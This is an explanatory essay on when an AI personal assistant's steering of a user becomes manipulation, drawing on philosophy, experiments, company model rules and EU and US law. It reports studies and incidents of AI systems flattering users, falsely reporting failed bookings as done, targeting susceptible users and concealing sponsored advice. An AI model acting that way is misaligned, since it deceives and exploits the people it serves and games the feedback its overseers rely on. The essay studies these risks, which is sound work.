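Even if Mara's assistant never steers her, other services still will. The streaming service plays the next episode automatically, and the delivery app sends her a discount at half past six. If the assistant refuses to steer her on principle, she has less help dealing with companies that want her to keep watching and ordering.

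The case for speaking up is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo. Suppose that at one in the morning, after a bad mark, Mara tells her assistant to email the university and withdraw her from her degree. Instead of sending the email immediately, a good human assistant would ask whether she wanted to wait until the office opens at nine, since nobody would read it before then. If she still wanted it sent right away, the assistant should send it.

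## When steering becomes manipulation

Mara's assistant could also keep her on the course without refusing to send her email. It could tell her that the email had bounced, or mention at one in the morning how proud her sister was when she enrolled. Either might work, and by Friday she might be glad she stayed. But if she found out how the assistant had done it, she would probably feel manipulated rather than overruled.

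Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. Most agree that it is neither rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to weigh, nor coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option. Many kinds of influence lie between the two, including charm, flattery, nagging and most advertising, and the main accounts differ on which of them are manipulative.

### Hidden influence, missing reflection and mistakes

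*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they make them. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their choice. The weaknesses can be ones that nearly everyone has, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal ones such as loneliness or money trouble. Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but a manipulator can also influence their feelings and desires without giving them any false belief.

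Defining manipulation as hidden influence explains why people feel played when they discover it, but doesn't easily account for open manipulation. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and most people who are guilt-tripped know what is happening. Susser and colleagues suspect that these manipulators are trying to hide their strategy and failing. That may be true of a clumsy guilt trip, but it is hard to believe about nagging.

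Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an attempt to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't *sufficiently* engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition doesn't require secrecy. One of his examples is a father who asks his adult child to visit by pointing out that he raised them, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice, but it also leaves no sharp boundary, and Sunstein accepts that manipulation comes in degrees.

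In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein gave a shorter definition of manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. As an example, he told the interviewer how dispirited he would be if people disliked his book, and that he had two children and two dogs. The older definition fits this example better, because the joke depends on everyone seeing through it, so it tricks no one.

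Other philosophers divide manipulation into trickery and pressure. Trickery gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an unfitting emotion or a distorted focus of attention. Pressure attaches a penalty to refusing, such as a friend's threat to sulk, but not one so severe that giving in is the only reasonable choice. Robert Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle also wrote and has since revised, explains that the mistake behind pressure is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgment. Someone who gives in to nagging while thinking that they shouldn't makes this mistake. But someone who is nagged for a phone and buys it because peace and quiet is worth the price may have made no mistake, so the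 account may leave out some pressure that most people would call manipulative.

### Three cases

Suppose Mara's assistant does three things in one week:

- *A disclosed nudge.* It switches autoplay off on weeknights, tells her it has done so because she wants more sleep, and lets her switch it back on with one tap.
- *An emotionally timed reminder.* Mara gets a bad mark. The assistant has learned that she studies more when she feels guilty, so it waits until late evening, when she is at her lowest, and tells her, "In September you said you'd never forgive yourself for dropping out." She did say that.
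- *A sponsored suggestion.* It tells her, "Since you want to sleep more, I'd try this weighted blanket." The company earns a commission on the blanket, which the assistant doesn't mention.

| Account | Disclosed nudge | Emotionally timed reminder | Sponsored suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Manipulative, because she can't see why it came then | Manipulative |
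| Too little reflection | Usually not manipulative | Manipulative to some degree, even if she sees through it | Manipulative |
| An induced mistake | Not manipulative, unless she keeps a setting she thinks she should change | Depends on whether the guilt is fitting | Manipulative |

The disclosed nudge is the easiest to defend. It still works partly through inertia, but Mara knows it is there and why. It would be harder to defend without the message. Susser and colleagues think that nutrition labels aren't manipulative but that placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is, since it acts outside people's awareness. Thaler and Sunstein defend such placement on the grounds that the food has to go somewhere. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counterexample, a man on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival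 for the same job out of the door as it closes.

The reminder is the hard case, and the closest to what a proactive assistant does all day. Every word is true, and Mara can read it and disagree, but she can't see why it arrived at that moment. If the assistant had added that it waited until she was upset because guilt works best on her then, the influence would no longer be hidden, though it would probably stop working too. Sunstein thinks ordinary reminders, such as a note that a bill is due, aren't manipulative, but this one supplies no fact she had forgotten and relies on how the old remark makes her feel.

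On Noggle's account, whether the reminder is manipulative depends on how Mara spent the month. If she has been avoiding her coursework, some guilt may be appropriate, and the reminder draws her attention to something that matters. If she worked hard and the exam was difficult, the guilt is a mistake, and the assistant has exploited it. An assistant built on this account would therefore need to judge what Mara *ought* to feel, and a calendar and a mark are poor evidence for that.

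Making the sponsored suggestion is wrong under all three accounts, even if the blanket is excellent. Mara has a false belief about the assistant. She thinks it chose the blanket for her, so she gives its advice more weight than she would give a salesman's.

### Manipulating someone for their own good

None of these accounts requires a selfish motive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would think the friend was right on balance. Many would also prefer an honest way to achieve the same thing if there was one, which suggests that something is wrong with the manipulation even when it helps.

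If the assistant tries to get Mara to go to bed by lying that her sister has already gone, it is being both manipulative and paternalistic. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that the manipulator in such a case still imposes an end on the other person. Mara wants more sleep, but she hasn't let the assistant decide whether or how she pursues that goal tonight.

Sunstein distrusts kind manipulators on more practical grounds. Someone with good reasons could simply give them, so someone who manipulates instead may be hiding an interest of their own. That suspicion is a sensible default, but it isn't proof of a hidden interest. An assistant may have turned to manipulation after giving Mara its reasons every Thursday since September without persuading her.

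Sunstein thinks consent can justify manipulation, but transparency alone can't. Suppose Mara tells her assistant on Sunday, "Make me feel guilty if I start a third episode," and it does so on Thursday. The guilt trip isn't hidden, and it isn't paternalistic if her Sunday request still counts as consent. But it works on her feelings more than her judgment, so by his account she has agreed to some manipulation. If the company had only stated in its terms of use that the assistant "may use emotional appeals", it would have told her about the practice without getting her agreement.

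### Manipulation that nobody planned

Susser and colleagues and Sunstein all think that manipulation has to be intentional, which makes their definitions hard to apply to software. Suppose a company trains an assistant to send messages that people answer. The system tries thousands of wordings and keeps the ones that get replies. Some of these are guilt trips, though nobody at the company chose them and perhaps nobody knows about them. On a strict reading of both definitions, nobody has manipulated Mara, even though she has received a guilt trip every week.

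Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, address this problem by separating four marks of manipulation, each of which researchers could try to measure:

1. **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. To look for one, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions, through the things those actions affect, to its reward. If one path runs from a message through Mara's guilt to a reply, the system has an incentive to affect her guilt.
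2. **Intent.** A system has intent, in this limited sense, if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness or blame.
3. **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
4. **Harm.** On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it.

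None of the four is easy to apply. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and not act on it, because training may never have produced the behaviour that the incentive rewards. Models can also manipulate without an incentive, for example by imitating guilt trips in the internet text they were trained on.

One way to test for intent is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. If Mara stops responding to remarks about her sister and the assistant keeps making them, it may only be repeating a stock phrase. If it switches to remarks about her savings, then drops those too when they don't work, its messages depend on how they affect her. This is much better evidence of intent than the wording of any one message, though a researcher would need a lot of her conversation history to see it.

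Covertness is hard to measure because people can be wrong about what influenced them, and asking whether an assistant changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which raises the same baseline problem as the formal models of changing preferences. It is also unclear whether bypassing someone's judgment is harmful in itself or only when it leads to a bad outcome.

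The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to think about manipulation by systems without human-like intentions. We could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that software manipulates anyone, or say that software does something similar to manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a more useful alternative, in which manipulation is a kind of carelessness. A manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to act. A training signal that counts replies fits this description well, because it rewards a guilt trip as much as a good reason. On Klenk's account, the company can also be held responsible for not checking which of these its assistant used. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that talk of a system's intent doesn't excuse its designers.

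### Models that learned whom to manipulate

The best-known demonstration of unplanned manipulation comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

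Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another, users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. That result depended on an artificial setup in which simulated users who took the risk had a good time and then rated the conversation highly.

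In the most worrying experiment, most users rewarded the model for good advice about their problems, and only 2% rewarded it for encouraging things like drug use. The model learned to identify these susceptible users from what they had written about themselves. It gave them that encouragement and gave the others sensible advice. A test of the model on 50 randomly chosen users would have had a 36% chance of including none of the people it treated badly.

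The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety training during the process barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation.

The model is very old, and its users were simulated. The researchers also made the susceptible users easy to recognise by generating backgrounds that implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Real people rarely describe themselves that way, but months of conversation may show an assistant with a user model quite clearly who accepts whatever it suggests.

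A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. Its standard tests had looked fine, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off. The episode shows that a large company trained a product on this kind of feedback and that its tests missed the result, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o targeted anyone.

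### Delaying a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 occasions when users said goodbye on six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In about two out of five cases, the chatbot replied with one of six tactics to keep the user from leaving. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others aroused curiosity, for instance by mentioning a selfie the companion had just taken. One of the six apps, designed for wellness, used none of these tactics.

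The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion that used either one of the tactics or a neutral farewell. The tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people leave at once after a neutral farewell, so this increase may be only a few extra messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

The guilt trips are easy to notice, so they may not count as successful manipulation on the hidden-influence account, though they clearly do on Sunstein's. Needy and controlling replies also made people more inclined to abandon the app, while the curiosity hooks annoyed them less. A company that measured only retention would probably end up using fewer guilt trips and more curiosity hooks, which would make its product look more respectful than it was.

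People don't use a personal assistant mainly for company, so it has less reason to keep someone talking at bedtime. But it can text first, without waiting for a goodbye. A message like "I noticed something odd about your spending" could bring Mara back to the app in much the same way as the selfie.

### Advice with a hidden sponsor

Several experiments have tested assistants that secretly favour one option. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people financial and emotional dilemmas to discuss with a chatbot. When the chatbot had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, 62% moved towards it on the financial questions, compared with 36% of those who used a neutral chatbot. On the emotional questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. A chatbot that also had a list of psychological tactics was no more effective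 than one with only the hidden aim. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the choices had no real consequences.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer and tiny real payments. People first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods. They then picked one of two funds that tracked the same fictional index. The first charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% at the end, while the second charged 6 units and took 3%. For someone investing 50 units at a time, the first fund is better, since (50 − 2) × 0.91 is about 43.7 and (50 − 6) × 0.97 is about 42.7. For someone investing 100, the second is better, by about 91.2 to 89.2. The ranking is the same however the index performs, so the correct choice doesn't depend on risk tolerance.

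The researchers instructed a chatbot running GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. They didn't tell it how to persuade anyone. In one version, people thought they were talking to a neutral AI adviser. In another, they learned that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice. A third group took advice by text from a person who stood to earn a commission. About 300 people had no adviser, and each combination below had a similar number:

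| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| AI presented as neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| AI presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |

When the researchers asked the same model for the better fund without telling it to promote one, it was right 99% of the time. So a single instruction that users couldn't see made the chatbot cause mistakes, when it would otherwise have prevented most of them. People who had worked as financial advisers were better at promoting their fund than the other human participants, but the AI still outperformed them in this smaller, exploratory comparison.

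The stakes were low enough to exaggerate the effect. Choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested all 100 units each time only about 6p on average, so they had little reason to check the chatbot's sums. People might be more careful with a pension. But real fees are often harder to compare, and an extra charge of half a percentage point a year reduces a lump sum's final value by about 14% over 30 years.

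Disclosure made no detectable difference, but it was weak. People knew that the bank had an interest in their decision but not which fund it favoured, and they may have reasoned that the advice was still better than nothing. A clearer warning might not help much either. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and labelling the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect. They also cite tests by Wu and colleagues in which commercial incentives led models to favour more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest.

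Researchers gave the chatbot its hidden aim in these studies, so the results show how well a biased assistant could work, but not how many assistants are biased. The studies also mostly measure a single choice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations, and treats those shifts as short-term. It is much harder to test whether Mara would notice the bias after 50 biased suggestions, or trust the assistant more because most of them turned out fine.

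### Does knowing the person help?

A personal assistant has far more information about its user than any of these chatbots had. The evidence is mixed on whether this would make it more persuasive.

Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that, overall, people found messages more persuasive when they matched their own personality or values. In studies with 1,788 people, ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals to suit particular profiles. A message for an extravert might emphasise parties, for example. However, the studies relied mostly on people's ratings of the messages, which don't show whether they would act on them.

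In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4 and measured how their opinions changed. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

In the largest test of whether personal information makes AI more persuasive, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. The conversations changed people's minds, but giving a model information about the person added less than a percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its replies with facts and evidence, made far more difference but also tended to make it less accurate.

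Hackenburg's result deserves the most weight because the study was very large and measured people's opinions rather than their impressions of a message. It contradicts the other two results less than it seems to. A fixed advertisement can be tailored to its reader only once, so a profile helps more there than in a conversation or in the longer trials of AI advice.

But all three studies tested what to say to a particular kind of person about a particular topic, not when to say it or what happens if the system can try again later. A profile that makes a political argument only 0.5 points more persuasive could still be very valuable to someone who wants to know which evening Mara will buy a blanket.

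### A weak moment and a stated goal

Companies were interested in when people are vulnerable long before they had language models. Susser and colleagues describe internal Facebook documents, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, about the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, insecure or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. A current-state model makes the same kind of estimate about one person every day, with much better evidence.

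Some researchers want assistants to forecast how a person will respond to each possible intervention. Ding and colleagues call such a forecaster a Personal World Model. They would use it to choose support that the person has agreed to, and they reject engagement as a measure of success. But, as with a hypernudge, a forecast of what works on Mara at 10:40 would be just as useful to someone trying to sell her something.

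The goal record supplies a reason in the customer's own words, which older advertising lacked. "Since you want to sleep more" is true, and it is also how a thoughtful friend would begin. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may interpret a robot's personalised behaviour as caring, and so trust it more and become easier to influence. The paper is about robots and doesn't test this claim, but the effect seems at least as plausible for an assistant that remembers what Mara said in September.

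Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes a fictional woman, Layla, who signs up for a boxing class. Her assistant tells her she needs equipment by Monday and lists some that fits her budget and will arrive in time. She wonders whether these are good products or just the advertised ones, but buys them because the reviews look positive and time is short. The charity doesn't show that any assistant sells things this way. The example is useful because everything Layla can check is accurate, including that she has a class on Monday and that the gloves are within her budget.

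Small biases would be especially hard to spot. Suppose an assistant scores blankets from 0 to 10 for how well they suit Mara, and adds half a point to any that pay a commission. The commission changes the recommendation only when a sponsored blanket is within half a point of the best one, so every biased recommendation is still fairly reasonable. Mara could look through a year of suggestions and find nothing to object to, while the company earned commissions from millions of people like her. Someone could detect the bias only by running the same requests without the commission and comparing the results.

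The more general version of this test is whether the assistant would have raised the subject at all without a sponsor. If Mara's sleep goal has been in her record since September and the first advice about it arrives in the week a blanket company starts paying, the goal is probably an excuse for the advice.

### Who pays for the assistant

Companies can earn money from an assistant through advertising, commissions or subscriptions, and each gives them a different reason to steer.

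In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the ads and place them below the answers, that advertisers couldn't influence the answers, and that it wouldn't show ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health. A labelled ad is very different from a sponsored suggestion disguised as advice, and on all three accounts it is no more manipulative than advertising elsewhere. The timing of ads is harder to police, because a conversation about being tired after exams might not count as sensitive even though it could be a good moment to sell Mara something.

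Meta says it keeps Muse separate from its advertising business. In December 2025, however, it began using conversations with its older assistant, Meta AI, to choose which ads and posts to show users in most countries. The separation is therefore a business decision, which Meta could presumably reverse.

Commissions matter more for assistants that buy things. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on each sale, and OpenAI said the fee didn't affect how products ranked. If that is right, rankings can be unbiased while the company still benefits from every extra purchase. An assistant could recommend the best blanket available and never mention that Mara might sleep better if she stopped drinking coffee at ten, because that advice would earn no commission.

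A subscription removes the outside sponsor but leaves the company with a strong interest in keeping the customer. Sunstein gives the example of a service that takes one click to join and several inconvenient encounters to leave. An assistant can keep people more gently, because someone who leaves may have to explain their whole life again to the next assistant. The memory that makes leaving harder also makes the assistant useful, so this isn't manipulative in itself. It becomes manipulative if the assistant exaggerates what Mara would lose, or if it is trained to meet a retention target and learns to make her doubt that she could manage without it.

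*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) compares AI assistants with doctors and lawyers, who have a duty to put their clients' interests first. It calls an AI system *loyal* to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose the rest, and give priority to the user. It argues that disclosure isn't enough, because companies tend either to bury the notice in terms that nobody reads or to show so many notices that people dismiss them, as they do with cookie banners. In the finance and shopping experiments, people followed biased advice about as often with a disclosure as without one. This gives the argument some support, so it would be better to remove commissions than to disclose them.

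A loyal assistant still has to decide what to do for the user, though. Aguirre and colleagues would ideally have the assistant learn people's values from revealed preferences, asking for their input when necessary. But even without advertisers, commissions or retention targets, an assistant that relied mainly on Mara's choices would queue the fourth episode every Thursday because she always watches it.

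## User controls, company rules and law

If an assistant wrongly infers from Mara's Thursdays that she no longer cares about sleep, her quickest remedy is to correct it. The main assistants all let her do this in some way, but they often store the same information in several places, so one correction may not be enough.

### Seeing, correcting and deleting

Anthropic lists all of Claude's memories about a user by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each one, or tell Claude in a chat what to change. Pausing memory keeps the existing memories but stops Claude from using them, while resetting it deletes them permanently. Data exports include all saved memories. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories Claude made from it, so if a user deletes a chat about a bad week, Claude may still have a note about that week.

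ChatGPT users can highlight a mistake in the memory summary and correct it. Some replies also have a "Sources" list of the past chats, files or emails that contributed, which could help Mara find out why ChatGPT keeps recommending early nights. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less, but it doesn't delete the source. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, saved memories, old chats and stored files, and disconnect any app that contains it. Switching memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user switches memory back on.

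Gemini had a similar problem in March 2026. Google told users who wanted it to forget something from a connected app to delete every chat that mentioned the information and disconnect the app, since Gemini could get it again from either source. Users could turn personalisation off for one chat, but it was on by default in the next. Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things, and Meta gives them a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

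These controls suit facts such as an employer's name, but an inferred goal is harder to correct because the assistant may infer it again from the same chats and calendar. Mara could write, "I still want more sleep, but Thursdays are an exception," which would probably help. But she can't adjust how disruptive the assistant assumes an unwanted interruption is to her. LookOut's users could do that in the 1990s, but OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's instructions for managing memory include no equivalent.

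### Switching prompts off

OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes one page where users can pause or delete each recurring task. When someone connects a bank account, ChatGPT may create a weekly update on their finances that they never requested. They can stop it without losing their other notifications, which is good design, but OpenAI has still made the first choice for them. OpenAI was more cautious with Pulse, a daily briefing it has since folded into scheduled tasks, and left Pulse's access to Gmail and Google Calendar off until the user turned it on.

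Users can struggle to turn off an AI feature even when it has an off switch. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes how the voice of Apple's Workout Buddy began congratulating him through his headphones at the gym. He had apparently agreed to the feature while clicking through the setup screens of an update. He spent much of his next few workouts searching the menus on his iPhone, and asking Siri only confused him further. The switch was in the Workout app on his watch, and it applied to only one type of workout, so the voice could still start talking on the elliptical machine after he had silenced it for weightlifting.

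Anyone who wants to turn off Workout Buddy entirely faces the same problem. Apple's user guide tells people to choose a workout before they reach the switch, and lists 12 types that the feature supports. iPhone Life's *How to Disable Your Workout Buddy & Make It Stick* confirms that no single setting turns it off for all of them. Separate switches make sense, since someone may want encouragement on a run but not while lifting weights, but Apple could have kept them and added one switch for everything.

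Workout Buddy also has a mute button for the current session, so a reviewer with a checklist could correctly report that users can see the feature, mute it and turn it off. A better test would ask 50 ordinary users to stop all the prompts, then measure how many succeed and how long they take. Companies could run the same test on a proactive assistant, whose prompts may come from a schedule, a connected app or a guess about the user's mood.

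### What companies tell their models

How an assistant uses stored information depends partly on how the company trained the model. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the behaviour Anthropic wants from its general-access models. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and also to care about their "deep interests", which Claude could neglect if it followed instructions naively.

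Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or moralising. People may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so Claude needn't teach programming to someone who just wants working code. Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign of manipulation.

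OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. The model should normally accept the user's goals and help the user avoid mistakes in pursuing them. If a goal seems to conflict with the user's long-term interests, the model may say so when the context suggests that pushback would be welcome, but the user decides. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to optimising for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

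Suppose Mara asks for a fourth episode at eleven. Under either document, the assistant could briefly mention her sleep goal, and should then play the episode if she still wants it. It couldn't falsely tell her that her sister had gone to bed. The documents differ a little on when to speak up. OpenAI's model would have to judge whether Mara would welcome the comment, and the goal she wrote in September is only modest evidence that she would. Claude would have more room to consider what she would endorse on reflection, which could lead it to mention her sleep or to decide that Thursdays with her sister matter more. Neither document has a rule for choosing between what Mara wants on Sunday and what she wants on Thursday.

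A reminder that waits until Mara feels guilty about a bad mark shows the differences more clearly. Claude would probably have to avoid it, because "I waited until you were upset" would be awkward to disclose. OpenAI's ban on agendas fits this case less well, since the assistant would be pursuing Mara's own goal. The ban lists psychological manipulation, but as a way of pursuing the model's agenda.

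The company that sells an assistant may not have trained its model. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it instructions that change much of its default behaviour, but forbids them to turn it against users' basic interests. HumaneBench's results suggest that such instructions strongly affect how a model behaves.

### Do models follow the rules?

Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules set for them. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution's ideals. In early 2025, OpenAI reported its first tests of how well models followed the Model Spec and said there was room for improvement.

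Compliance is hard to measure when the rules conflict. Later in 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies many requests that forced a choice between values, such as being helpful and respecting someone's autonomy. They found more than 70,000 cases where the models' responses differed substantially. They also had three language models judge whether replies complied with OpenAI's rules. The three agreed with one another only moderately, so some apparent violations may come from ambiguous rules.

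ImpactBench counted GPT-5.6 Terra's firm advice to turn down a job as a failure. Someone could read the Model Spec as permitting the reply because it followed the user's wishes, or as forbidding it because Terra had overstated its confidence.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Companies can rewrite their own rules, but in the European Union they also have to obey the AI Act. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

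The ban on manipulation applies only if a case has all of these elements:

1. Technique. The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Material distortion. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. A changed decision. The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
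4. Significant harm. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it does require material distortion of a person's behavior and significant harm. Being deep in debt could count as one of these vulnerabilities, but being tired or sad after an exam isn't on the list.

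The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the courts have the final word. The Commission tells regulators to consider how severe a harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. A company can break the law without intending harm.

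Suppose that at half past ten every weeknight, Mara's assistant tells her, "You wanted an early night." The message is true and she can see it, so it is hard to call the technique subliminal or deceptive. She can ignore it, and the research on reminders suggests she usually will, so it doesn't appreciably impair her judgment. On some nights she may go to bed when she would otherwise have stayed up, which would meet the third element. But neither an extra half hour of sleep nor half an hour less with her sister is a significant harm. The nudge therefore probably falls outside the ban, because it doesn't meet three of the four elements.

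A hidden version might also escape the ban. In its guidelines, the Commission discusses a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. It concludes that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, Article 5 doesn't ban covert paternalism in itself. An assistant could secretly time its reminders for Mara's weakest moments, provided that going to bed was good for her.

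The ban is more likely to apply to an assistant that detects that a user can't pay the rent, hides cheaper options and pressures them into an expensive loan. It is less clear how it applies to small losses spread over many people. If biased suggestions cost ten million users €5 a year each, they would lose €50 million a year in total, but few would notice. Article 5 mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the total counts.

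### Profiling and consumer law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, finances, preferences or behaviour. A user model fits that definition. Profiling is legal, but the company needs a lawful basis for it, and the rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. A note that Mara probably has insomnia may therefore need her explicit consent, even if the assistant inferred it only from her television habits.

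The GDPR gives people a right to see their data, correct inaccuracies and, in many cases, have the data erased. A guess about Mara is still her personal data, but it is harder to correct than a date of birth because she and the company may disagree about whether it is wrong. Her right to take data to another service covers only what she provided, which regulators interpret as including observed activity but not the company's inferences. Claude's export of its memories goes further than this right requires.

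People can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. A stricter rule covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. It doesn't cover a bedtime reminder. Regulators can still use the GDPR indirectly against products that foster attachment. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for violations that included having no proper legal basis for processing people's data and no effective age checks. The authority didn't have to decide whether users had become dependent.

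Consumer law deals better with the sponsored blanket example. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a transactional decision they wouldn't otherwise take. It doesn't require significant harm, and it specifically prohibits some kinds of hidden paid promotion. The European Commission interprets "transactional decision" broadly enough to include continuing to scroll through a feed, so the directive may also cover some tricks that keep people using an app.

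The Commission thinks these rules have gaps. Its 2024 review of consumer law estimated that problems such as manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission plans to address these problems in a Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act can't impose any duties until the Parliament and the member states have agreed on a text, which often takes more than a year.

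### American law

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a law against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

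Mara's nightly reminder wouldn't count as unfair under the unfairness test because it does no substantial injury, which is much the same reason it escapes Article 5. The test also requires that people can't reasonably avoid the injury, so off switches have some legal importance. A company would struggle to argue that users could have avoided a harm if it took them several gym visits to find the setting.

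Amazon's Prime case shows how American law can deal with steering. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The case relied partly on a law on online subscriptions. It would be a useful precedent against an assistant that obstructs cancellation, but much less so against one that makes Mara doubt she could manage without it.

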